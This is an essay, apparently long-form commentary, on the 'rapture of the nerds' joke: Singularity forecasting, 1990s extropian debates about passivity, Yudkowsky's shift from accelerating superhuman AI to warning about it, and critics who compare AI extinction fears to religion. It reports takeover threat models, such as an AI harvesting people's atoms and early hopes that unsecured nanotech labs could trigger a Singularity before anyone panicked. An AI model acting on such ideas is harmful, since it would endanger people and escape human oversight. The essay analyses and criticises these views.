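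*The Spike* also contains a small forecast that anyone can check without knowing how Broderick felt about death. To show that computing power was still growing fast, he looked at the largest known prime number. The record had 378,632 digits in September 1996, 909,525 in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999. Using a friend's method, he put the chance of a three-million-digit prime by November 2001 at nearly 80%. On 14 November 2001 a volunteer's computer found one with just over four million digits. Broderick had also written that the trend was speeding up, but the acceleration did not last. The record set in October 2024 has 41 million digits, so since 1999 the length has doubled about every six years, compared with less than a year and a half when he was writing.

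### Do people date utopia to save themselves?

One version of the joke implies that believers who are looking for rescue will choose dates that come just in time to save them. Glenn Zorpette suspected this in IEEE Spectrum, where he called the forecasts "conveniently short". He wrote that a conscious computer 400 years from now is no use to someone obsessed with dying, who wants it within 25 years at most.

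Kevin Kelly of Wired had turned the suspicion into a rule in a 2007 blog post. He described how Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected the dates by which various people publicly expected to upload their minds, and found that the dates matched the years in which those people would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar, so Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau Law, which holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at about the latest date that would still save them. This was the remark about utopians that John Markoff paired with MacLeod's phrase in the New York Times.

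Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the rule in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI that the Singularity Institute had collected, going back to the mid-twentieth century. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year and compared it with how long the forecaster could expect to live. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, as they should have if Kelly were right.

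The predictions were not good, however. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates were similar to those of amateurs and to forecasts that had already failed. Zorpette was therefore right that forecasters put it at a convenient distance, but probably wrong about why. A date 20 years away is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough off that the forecaster won't have to answer for a mistake for some time, which suits a forecaster of 30 as well as one of 60.

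*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2017), a later survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, had similar results. The length of a researcher's career, a fair stand-in for age, did not predict when they expected machines to outperform people at every task, but the region where they had studied did. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in about 74. Culture seems to affect the forecasts, as Geraci might have guessed, but the earlier dates came from the region where Christianity is less common.

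Neither study quite tests what Maes noticed, though. She looked at people who expected to upload their minds, whereas the studies looked at predictions of human-level AI, which wouldn't in itself let anyone avoid death. People may well consider their own lifespans when they predict uploading but not when they predict human-level AI. Maes's sample was small, and there seems to be no study of uploading forecasts as large as Armstrong and Sotala's.

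### What the record supports

By 2026, many forecasts about AI could be checked against what had happened, which was a better way to judge them than examining the forecasters. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and the "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting world events, had missed by the most. AI experts did better but had also underestimated AI. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd, more bullish than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on a very hard mathematics test by the end of the year, but they reached 94% in September.

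The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Because they have every motive to exaggerate, a listener who applied the joke's third step would have trusted them least. That would have been reasonable in advance, but a listener who went on to the fourth step and expected little from AI would have done worse than one who simply believed them. Carrico's comparison with a pile of abacuses has also aged badly. AI, at least, has not followed Cole-Turner's pattern of a date that recedes as it approaches. Most forecasters have had to move their predicted dates earlier.

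Todd's results support the first part of Vinge's forecast, that machines would quickly catch up with people at intellectual work. But eighteen months is a short time, and forecasters who have been too cautious may overcorrect. The results also leave open whether machines that improve themselves will set off the runaway that Vinge described.

Today's models are very little help in judging whether uploading is possible. They learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and nobody had to scan a brain or crack the neural code to build them. Their success is evidence that intelligent machines can be built without solving Horgan's problem. Uploading would still require solving it, because a copy of a particular person has to preserve whatever makes that person who they are. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about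 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what Rose thought might matter. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), says that no law of physics forbids uploading but that the details may take centuries.

Believers answer that superhuman AI would do those centuries of research in a few years. It might, but then the date for uploading depends on a machine that does not yet exist, and on how quickly it could run experiments on living tissue, which faster thinking can speed up only so much. The forecast for uploading should be discounted much more for wishful thinking than the forecast for AI, which now has a record that people can check, because it still rests largely on the judgement of people who would like it to be true.

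## Does belief in the Singularity make people passive?

Even someone who grants that the Singularity may come can object that anyone who expects rescue will stop working on the problems in front of them. The belief does seem to have made a few people complacent. But its keenest believers worked hard to bring the Singularity about, and for some years their hurry was more worrying than idleness would have been.

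### "Singularity-worship", December 1996

The extropians argued about this on their email list after a discussion of cryonics turned to the cost of reviving the frozen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, said it would cost nothing, because revival would come after the Singularity, when everything would be free. Anders Sandberg lost patience ("I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!"). He complained that many extropians saw the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", though it had no more real support than the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. He argued that people could estimate from known science what repairing frozen cells would take, but nobody could say what the Singularity required. He called the expectation that one invention would solve every problem "plain wishful thinking".

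Others joined in the same day. In *Singularity-worship*, Forste (1996) was distressed that talk of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list, and asked how many members did practical work such as writing free software. Forste's post appeared well over a year before *The Cassini Division*, on the list where Charles Stross remembers first running into Ken MacLeod. MacLeod was therefore not the first to compare the Singularity to the Rapture, though Forste didn't mention nerds.

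James Rogers, who was writing a free database, called the Singularity an "excuse not to do anything" and thought people should act as though it would never happen. The Singularity reminded E. Shaun Russell of doomsayers, whose slogan, "the end is near," also works with "singularity" in place of "end."

The best-remembered line of the exchange was that the Singularity had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Max More probably wrote it, though the evidence comes from other people's quotations. Yudkowsky later credited Sandberg ("I believe"), but the sentence isn't in the message that started the dispute. Email programs add an arrow in front of a line each time someone quotes it. In Yudkowsky's reply, Sandberg's outburst has two arrows and the "earmarks" line has one, so Yudkowsky seems to have been answering someone else's reply to Sandberg.

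Yudkowsky addressed two critics by name, "my good Lyle and More". Hal Finney, another member, had written that day that he agreed with "Max's general point" and wondered whether the movement's principles should mention critical thinking. Hanson (1996), in *Go "Old Farts" Go!*, and Ken Kittlitz both quote him. The critic Yudkowsky was answering had also called for "critical thinking, creativity, and hard work", so Max More probably wrote the line (about 80% likely), though Lyle could have.

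### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky took the charge of idleness personally. He had just put up a web page on raising human intelligence with existing techniques, and he asked Lyle and More what they had done and what their excuse was.

Yudkowsky divided problems into two kinds. People had to solve the "pre-Singularity" problems, which included AI, nanotechnology and the nature of consciousness. The "post-Singularity" problems mattered only so far as they affected what to do now, and smarter minds could handle the rest. These included whether the Singularity was a good thing ("Almost certainly"), whether "the Powers" (superhuman minds) would be ethical ("of course"), and whether anyone could revive frozen people ("consider the alternative"). Those answers were all he needed to know about them for the time being.

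He said that his views came from thinking about intelligence and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He had learned from reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the work of a smarter person is almost impossible to comprehend, and from designing software that greater ability in a field speeds up progress there enormously. He believed the same was true of raising intelligence itself, and concluded that "there will be a Singularity".

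The conclusion doesn't follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, as Damien Sullivan later pointed out to science-fiction readers. But Yudkowsky was right that the argument was about minds, which a critic could answer without bringing up religion. He also admitted he could see why it looked like "religious ecstasy" to everyone else.

Yudkowsky could not see how anybody got from his position to inactivity, since he was saying that people should make superhuman minds as soon as possible and let them handle the rest. But he also told the list that there was no use discussing anything that would happen in a world with such minds, because "They'll solve it in seconds." This partly supports the critic. Yudkowsky was far from passive about reaching the Singularity, but he left every problem after it to the new minds, including whether they would treat people well.

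### Cryonics and chickens

Some members admitted that the idea had affected them. Peter McCluskey called it one of the most powerful motivators possible, because a sudden transition made it easier to imagine one person deciding whether friendly or hostile beings would dominate the future. Sandberg guessed that it would make 95% of people passive. He thought they would be frightened to hear that individuals could change the entire future, and would ask their politicians to prevent it. This passivity would come from fear of responsibility rather than the hope of rescue in the joke.

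McCluskey also said that the idea made him "more complacent" about some things, such as cryonics research. Eugene Leitl replied, "The harm's done, already". He thought so few scientists worked on freezing and reviving people that one more competent researcher would make a large difference. Leitl added that he wasn't doing any such research himself and hadn't signed up to be frozen. Paul Wakfer, who was doing both, thought the Singularity idea had perhaps harmed cryonics on balance. Nobody had shown that a person frozen by the methods of the time could come back with any mental faculties intact. Wakfer called it "insane" to long for the future and do virtually nothing to improve the odds of seeing it.

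Wakfer's next message shows that McCluskey had answered that Wakfer was exaggerating, because Wakfer couldn't know how soon McCluskey would need freezing or what else McCluskey could do with his time and money. That is a reasonable defence. Someone who neglects one project to work on another isn't passive, but an outsider who cares mostly about the first project will find it hard to distinguish this from passivity.

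A clearer case came up the following summer, and Yudkowsky (1997) reported it in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* even though it counted against him. A professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens, had read his essay on the Singularity and liked it, but remarked that he might as well retire, since everything he did was going to be obsolete. Yudkowsky replied that the work was already useful and that feeding more people would help bring the Singularity closer, and the professor decided not to retire. Yudkowsky conceded that the idea could lead to passivity and asked how to present it so that this wouldn't happen again.

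Russell answered that it takes people to make the Singularity happen, so if everyone sat back and worshipped it, it would never come. But one scientist's retirement would hardly delay it, so each believer can wait while the others do the work. Sandberg had a better suggestion, to tell people that they could affect what kind of Singularity it would be. A small elite might transcend and leave everybody else behind, many new kinds of beings might appear, or things might happen with no attempt to control them. Individual choices would make each of these more or less likely. Somebody who accepts this has a reason to act even if the Singularity is certain to come.

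### Critics who wanted other problems solved

More raised the complaint again in a 2002 dialogue with Ray Kurzweil, in which he worried about "passive singularitarians", people who wait for the Singularity instead of working for the future they want. Kurzweil hardly fit that description. A few years later he was reportedly taking about 250 supplement pills a day in the hope of living long enough to benefit. But that effort was for himself, and it would not reassure a critic who worries about poverty or the climate. More was still writing about the subject in 2025, when his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, included essays titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

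In 2007 Jamais Cascio, a futurist and co-founder of an environmental website, turned the complaint into a slogan: the Singularity is not a sustainability strategy. He was warning against relying on machines that might never arrive to solve climate change. Someone who expects the Singularity can still agree that people should work on climate change without counting on it.

Stross argued the point in *The 21st century*, a set of questions and answers that he seems to have written in 2009. His answer on the Singularity was "Forget it." He thought "the rapture of the nerds" would probably be a "non-participatory event for 99.999% of humanity", unless people were very unlucky, and recommended Pascal's Wager in reverse. Blaise Pascal had argued that people should live as though God exists, because they stand to gain everything if he does and lose little if he doesn't. Stross advised people to plan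 as though the Singularity will not happen. He reasoned that if it does happen and the machines take an interest in humanity, everyone's plans will be useless anyway, but if it doesn't, anyone who waited for AI to save them from the rising sea will be in serious trouble.

Rogers gave the same advice in 1996, but Stross adds a reason. His argument works well against waiting, but only if nothing people do beforehand affects how the Singularity turns out. If preparation could turn a bad outcome into a good one, planning as though the Singularity won't happen would leave people worse off if it does, which is the case Stross wrote off. He didn't regard AI as harmless, since in the same piece he listed it among the possible sources of "existential surprise" in the century ahead.

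Critics of the Singularity also leave some questions for later. In October 2007 a commenter on Amor Mundi, describing their differences, told Dale Carrico that he deferred more considerations to future generations. Deferring is sensible when later generations will know more and the delay doesn't close off any options. Yudkowsky's 1996 rule was similar, but it deferred to superhuman minds instead of future generations. If those minds turn out to be hostile, nobody will get a second chance to ask whether they are ethical.

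### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky (1996) said in *Interim purpose*, an exchange he copied to the extropians in November, that he was more certain that they would be than that the sun would rise the next day. His correspondent, Tim Freeman, wanted the best possible chance of reaching the Singularity, even if that took longer, and said that nobody knew how to build a stable superhuman mind. Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because he doubted that civilisation would last long enough for a slow one. He thought that even an unstable mind could probably reach the Singularity within three months, whether or not it survived.

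Yudkowsky gave his reasons during the December dispute. He argued that a mind with goals can ask what each goal is for, and that a smart enough mind will question all of them until it reaches one that needs no further justification. He called this the Meaning of Life and thought it was probably the same for everyone. In his "professional opinion", any mind smart enough to be a serious threat to humanity would therefore be bound by it. A day later he argued against giving machines anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because built-in rules might interfere with this search and backfire. He added that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether people got "ground up for spare atoms".

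The argument is flawed because a mind that questions its goals has to judge them by some standard, and if its only standards are the goals it began with, it may examine them thoroughly and still keep them.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate email list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He designed it to answer the charge of idle talk. His announcement, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), repeated three complaints about the extropians' list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to act, and too many of the posts were poor. Members of the new list would propose companies, ask for money and offer each other web space. He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons" and was prepared to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because he said the movement had more brains than money.

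Yudkowsky also barred discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle", along with nearly all philosophy, ethics and morality. He said these were legitimate questions, but that people should take them back to the extropians. This made the movement more practical, but it left no place within it to ask whether the project was a good idea. His rules for believers, *The Singularitarian Principles*, included one headed "Activism". At the end of August 1999 he was still describing, as good news, how some AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory on the internet could bring about the Singularity "before anyone has time to panic".

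In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided money. Its original purpose was to build superhuman AI soon. That same year he began working on how to give such a machine a morality, and in 2001 the institute published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. In his 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that he had previously found any justification he could for not spending time on this problem. He seems to have begun the work as a precaution and only gradually become convinced, by about 2003, that it was necessary.

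He later judged his early writings severely. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he said it would have been too prideful to exclaim that he had almost destroyed the world. He has also asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he warned that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because it could use their atoms for something else. He had mentioned the same danger in 1996, including the use of people's atoms, but only to dismiss it.

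Yudkowsky had been working all along, but he had treated the question of whether the new minds would be ethical as one that could wait. He later decided that people had to solve it first.

### When waiting makes sense

Waiting for the Singularity is reasonable only for someone who thinks it will happen and turn out well no matter what they do. In January 1999 Chris Wolcomb, whom Sandberg quotes, sorted people into four camps by whether they thought the Singularity was inevitable and whether they wanted it. Only those who thought it was inevitable and wanted it could relax, and even they might prefer to hurry it along. Wolcomb's scheme has no camp for people who think the Singularity is coming but could still turn out good or terrible. Sandberg had described that position in 1997, and Yudkowsky adopted it a few years later.

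Suppose a believer gives the Singularity a 99% chance of going well if nobody makes a special effort. Safety work can then add at most one percentage point, and most people would rather spend their lives on something else. If the chance is 20%, safety work could add up to 80 points. Nobody knows how many it would actually add, but a person who waits while others build the machines is accepting the 20% chance. The only worse choice would be to help build them faster, which was the purpose of Yudkowsky's 1999 list.

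With this change, the comparison with the Rapture loses the promise of rescue. Darby's followers could wait because they believed God would remove them before the disasters began, but a believer who expects disaster by default expects no such rescue. The Yudkowsky of 1999 was closer to another group of Protestants, the postmillennialists, who thought Christ would return only after Christians had built a better world. Many of them campaigned against slavery and drink in nineteenth-century America. But like Darby's followers, they were sure of the outcome, and Yudkowsky no longer was after he changed his mind.

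Some of the resemblance remains. Believers still expect the world to change completely soon, and they still see a special role for the few people who understand this. McCluskey found the idea of such a role motivating in 1996, when he imagined one person tipping the balance between friendly and hostile machines. The idea is also flattering, so a critic may still suspect people of believing it for the wrong reasons. Pessimism can also make people passive again, because someone who is certain of disaster has as little reason to work as someone who is certain of rescue.

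### What would show it?

Economists have tested whether people who expect the Rapture act on that belief. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered followers of Harold Camping a choice shortly before his Judgement Day of May 2011. They could have five dollars immediately or a larger sum, up to hundreds of dollars, after that date. Nearly all of the followers took the five dollars. Someone who believed, as Yudkowsky did in 1996, that everything would be free after the Singularity ought to make the same choice if the larger payment came late enough.

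Cascio and Stross's charge has a closer parallel in politics. Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who expected the Second Coming were less likely than others to support government action on global warming. The study was a survey, so something else about these believers could explain part of the difference. Still, it suggests that expecting at least one kind of rescue can make people less willing to support action, as Cascio's slogan implies.

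A similar study of singularitarians would start following people before they came to expect the Singularity, and compare them with people of the same age, income and politics who never expected it. It would record whether they saved less for old age, gave less to other causes or dropped long projects. It would also record what they did instead, to distinguish people like Yudkowsky's professor, who nearly gave up useful work, from people like McCluskey, who said he had better uses for his time. And it would need to separate believers who thought a good outcome was assured from those who didn't, since only the first group has a reason to relax.

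The extropians had no such data. They had McCluskey's admission, Sandberg's guess of 95% and the professor, who changed his mind within a minute. Stross gave no data either. The visible record also favours the believers, because people who start mailing lists and institutes leave archives, while someone who read about the Singularity in 1997 and stopped making an effort probably left none.

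## How is the phrase turned against warnings about AI?

The phrase began as a joke about people who expected to be saved. Critics now use it, or the comparison behind it, against people who fear that AI will kill everyone. It seems a poor fit, because these people fear AI rather than hope to be saved by it.

Critics say that people who hope for godlike machines and people who fear them both think such machines are near, got the idea from the same small group of people, and bring attention and authority to those who build AI. A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others.

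The connection predates ChatGPT. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), excerpted on the bookseller Powell's website, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described two ways the Singularity might end. People might die in the flesh and stay conscious inside a computer, or a new superconsciousness might annihilate them in an instant. Lanier thought both resembled the Rapture because "they can never be verified by the living". The living may be unable to verify the final instant, but they can watch the machines improve in the years before it.

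### Heaven, extinction and nothing in between

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, said in a podcast conversation with the historian Nils Gilman that "there is something to 'the rapture of the nerds'" (Gilman 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*). Kelly said that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between", and he found this rather silly. Gilman takes this as a reference to Doctorow and Stross's 2012 novel, but the New York Times had paired a remark of Kelly's with the phrase in 2009, so Kelly may already have known it by then.

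Kelly thinks people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. He says language was one, and nobody announced it at the time. He adds that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before lift-off, so the AI Singularity always seems about to happen. He is right about the curve, which has the same shape everywhere, and anyone who claims to see the bend in it this year deserves suspicion. But a quantity that grows exponentially still passes fixed levels on particular dates. Warnings about AI are mostly about such levels, such as the ability to design a deadly virus, and a machine could reach one while the curve looked the same as ever.

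The people Gilman quotes also allow for more outcomes between heaven and disaster than Kelly suggests. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI to do what people want), put the odds of human extinction this decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither figure implies heaven in the remaining cases. Kelly calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement with new problems at every step. His real disagreement with Hubinger is over whether life could stay like that once machines were much smarter than people, which neither the joke nor the history of language can settle.

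Gilman also uses the phrase, and builds a larger theory on it. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin thought that Marxists and fascists were trying to "immanentize the eschaton", that is, to bring about the last judgement themselves, in this world and in their own time. Gilman says the AI industry, "doomer and rapture-expecting alike", is repeating this without having read Voegelin. (A doomer is someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity.) In both camps, he writes, "a small caste of initiates" believes it is overseeing a technical process that is about to deliver the final verdict.

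Gilman wrote his essay after Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". The news spread so widely that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wondered why news of earlier resignations had not. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, publicly backed Coxon, and Marks said that competition keeps alarmed people building AI. Gilman does not dismiss this, and he adds a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about an unnamed chief executive who regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best available outcome, since nothing smaller would make governments act.

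Voegelin's theory fits some of these people much better than others. The revolutionaries he described wanted to bring about the end and thought they were entitled to do so. That could describe a chief executive who feels chosen to build superhuman AI, but Coxon gave up his part in the process because he thought it might kill people.

West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) argues, without using theology, that people who fear AI and people who welcome it share a premise. The blogger has followed "techno-optimists" for nearly twenty years and says they are optimistic about how fast and how large the coming changes will be. In the blogger's view, they don't much mind whether the result is wonderful or catastrophic, "as long as it's big and soon". Because the doomsters grew out of this movement, the blogger calls their quarrel with the optimists "essentially a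 sectarian disagreement". AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, similarly treated the two camps' views in a 2025 position paper as optimistic and pessimistic stories about the same machine.

This description is fair, but a shared premise is a fault only if it is false. Two doctors who disagree about whether a tumour will respond to treatment both believe that the patient has a tumour, and that shared belief doesn't make them a sect. To show that people who fear AI are merely a sect, a critic needs evidence that AI won't become powerful soon.

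### The TESCREAL label

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the most detailed case that the movements they call TESCREAL share a social circle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe. The rationalists are a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future matter enormously because so many people may live then. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built quickly, embraced the label and put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

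Torres relies on the comparison with religion, not on MacLeod's phrase. In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that some twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion provides, so they invented "a new, secular religion". It offers eternal life through technology and resurrection through cryonics. Its God is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can match people at any mental task. If AGI turns on its makers, it becomes a demon, a word Torres notes Elon Musk used.

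In this account, people who warn about AI are afraid of losing heaven. As AGI came closer, some believers began to worry that the plan would backfire and destroy the paradise along with humanity. Torres's best evidence is Yudkowsky's reply to someone who asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said that enough should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres also argues that for a longtermist, the worst thing about extinction would be the trillions of people who would never exist, rather than the eight billion deaths.

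Gebru and Torres published an academic version in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the project aims to explain how AGI became a dominant goal.

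Much of this history is accurate. Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg all argued on the extropians' email list in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the Singularity before he began warning about it. The label is less useful for predicting what any particular person believes, which is Brennan's main complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

Brennan grants that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share assumptions that outsiders may find bizarre, including that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Hearing the term "liberal democracy" would help the peasant, but not in judging which party was right about taxes. Brennan thinks Torres keeps confusing the premises of a conversation with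 the beliefs of everyone in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Brennan responds to the charge of religion by arguing that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This answers the sneer but leaves open whether the hope of reaching the stars makes people worse judges of evidence.

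A second reply is more damaging to Torres's argument. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't think the danger is tiny, so their case doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Hubinger's 10% estimate implies 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Someone who believed that estimate would take it seriously even if she cared only about her own grandchildren.

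Brennan therefore concludes that the real disagreement is factual, because whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI could cause extinction within 30 years. Later in the essay, Brennan contradicts this by saying the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first explanation is better, partly because Torres and Yudkowsky want similar things in the meantime. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium that may be permanent.

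Torres has continued to apply the label to new warnings. Torres (2026) wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* of an apparent "coordinated effort" among "TESCREAL folks" to publicise Coxon's resignation. Campaigners do coordinate, so there may have been such an effort, but that does not affect whether Coxon described the industry accurately.

### Who gains from the fear?

People who promote AI clearly gain from raising hopes about it. Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, and Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, compared this to a preacher's pitch: "millennium is coming, so tithe your money now". It is less clear what a company gains by warning that its product might kill its customers.

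James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, never uses the phrase in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, but he writes of "prophets" and "machine godhood" and says that the rationalists' work "read like medieval theology". He argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it themselves, and that by saying it may end the world, they present themselves as the only ones fit to handle it, a role that requires vast capital and little regulation. In his account, the public meanwhile forgets about existing harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers, or the trauma of moderators who label violent images so that AI can recognise them. Once people accept that superintelligence is inevitable, he says, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

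O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. He concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way as soon as it conflicts with profit. That seems right about OpenAI. But if warnings can conflict with profit, not all of them serve it, and the charge that they do can't apply to people like Coxon whose warnings are a nuisance to their employers.

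Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites an American executive order as evidence that governments put distant dangers first, because it placed its strictest duties on the largest future models, but President Trump had revoked the order eleven months before the essay appeared. He also says the predicted arrival of human-level AI keeps getting later, but most forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier.

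O'Sullivan says his argument isn't about whether superintelligence will arrive. But attention to a danger is a distraction only if the danger is small or remote. If Hubinger's 10% is roughly right, a government that set up an office to study extinction would be doing its job, and it could still protect warehouse workers. O'Sullivan's own proposals include making developers prove a system is safe before releasing it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many of the people he criticises want the same. He also concedes that their abstract work clarified questions of control, which later helped more practical researchers.

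Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks a wider set of hopes in *More Everything Forever* (Becker, 2025), including space colonies and immortality as well as superintelligent AI. He makes the comparison with religion, without MacLeod's phrase, in an interview titled *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025). He says technology billionaires have "almost a religious faith", which he traces partly to Christian millenarians of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to Becker, this faith gives them "moral absolution" and the assurance that no limit, not even death, will hold them and that whatever enriches them also helps humanity.

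Becker's account avoids a problem that other critics run into. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", whereas Torres describes people who believed the story before there was much of an industry. Critics who call the story both a cynical advertisement and a sincere faith need to explain how it can be both. Becker argues that people find it easy to believe what pays them. This explains well why people would hope for a paradise that their own company will build, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would fear extinction.

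The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote about the "nanotech rapture" for IEEE Spectrum in 2008, links the fear to Becker's subject in his Soft Machines review, *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. He says the rationalists began by exploring the dark side of the Singularity, and that their extreme scenarios crowded out attention to the ordinary problems new technologies cause, a point he credits to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Like O'Sullivan's complaint, that point depends on how likely the extreme scenarios are.

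In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists ways AI companies might benefit from fear of AI. It could make their product sound powerful, distract people from nearer harms, or persuade governments to ban everyone but a few large companies. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is not neutral, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. As evidence that the warnings are not a corporate plot, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics not backed by any company. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

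The survey is good evidence against a corporate plot, although academics also benefit when their field sounds important. The point about company heads shows only that they are sincere. Torres would agree that they believed it all along, but would see the belief itself as the problem.

After Coxon resigned, people on Twitter accused those who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) says that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks because they want AI left unregulated. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings. Since there are interested parties on both sides, readers can use funding to decide whose claims to check carefully, but not to decide who is right.

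### Resemblance as a reason to ignore a warning

Some critics treat the likeness to old prophecies as sufficient reason to discount warnings about AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot says that the predicted catastrophe is "no different than the ones of yesteryears". Thelot concludes from this that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old anxieties they express. This reasoning applies the genetic fallacy to government. A ministry that followed the advice would judge warnings by their literary form, and would have to ignore a true one if it sounded enough like biblical prophecy.

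Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and international security, is more careful in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He says that the white-hot excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, which is a reason to look harder before reaching a verdict. A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) compares the industry's conviction to "the Christian rapture" and then predicts a different apocalypse, the collapse of an economy that depends on belief in AI. That forecast also resembles a prophecy, and it too should be judged on the figures.

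*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) cites Archbishop Wulfstan, who preached in England in 1014 that "this world is in haste, and it is nearing the end". The world did not end, and Robbins presents this as a lesson about elites and their predictions of doom. But Wulfstan was preaching during a Viking invasion that had already driven the king abroad, and two years later the Dane Cnut took the English throne. Although the archbishop was wrong about the end of the world, he was right that his country was in serious trouble. Anyone who ignored him because preachers always talk like that would have overlooked the danger from the Vikings.

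### People who ask for a halt

The joke works least well against people who want to stop AI development. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Most of the public then moved on, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes, but Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, did not.

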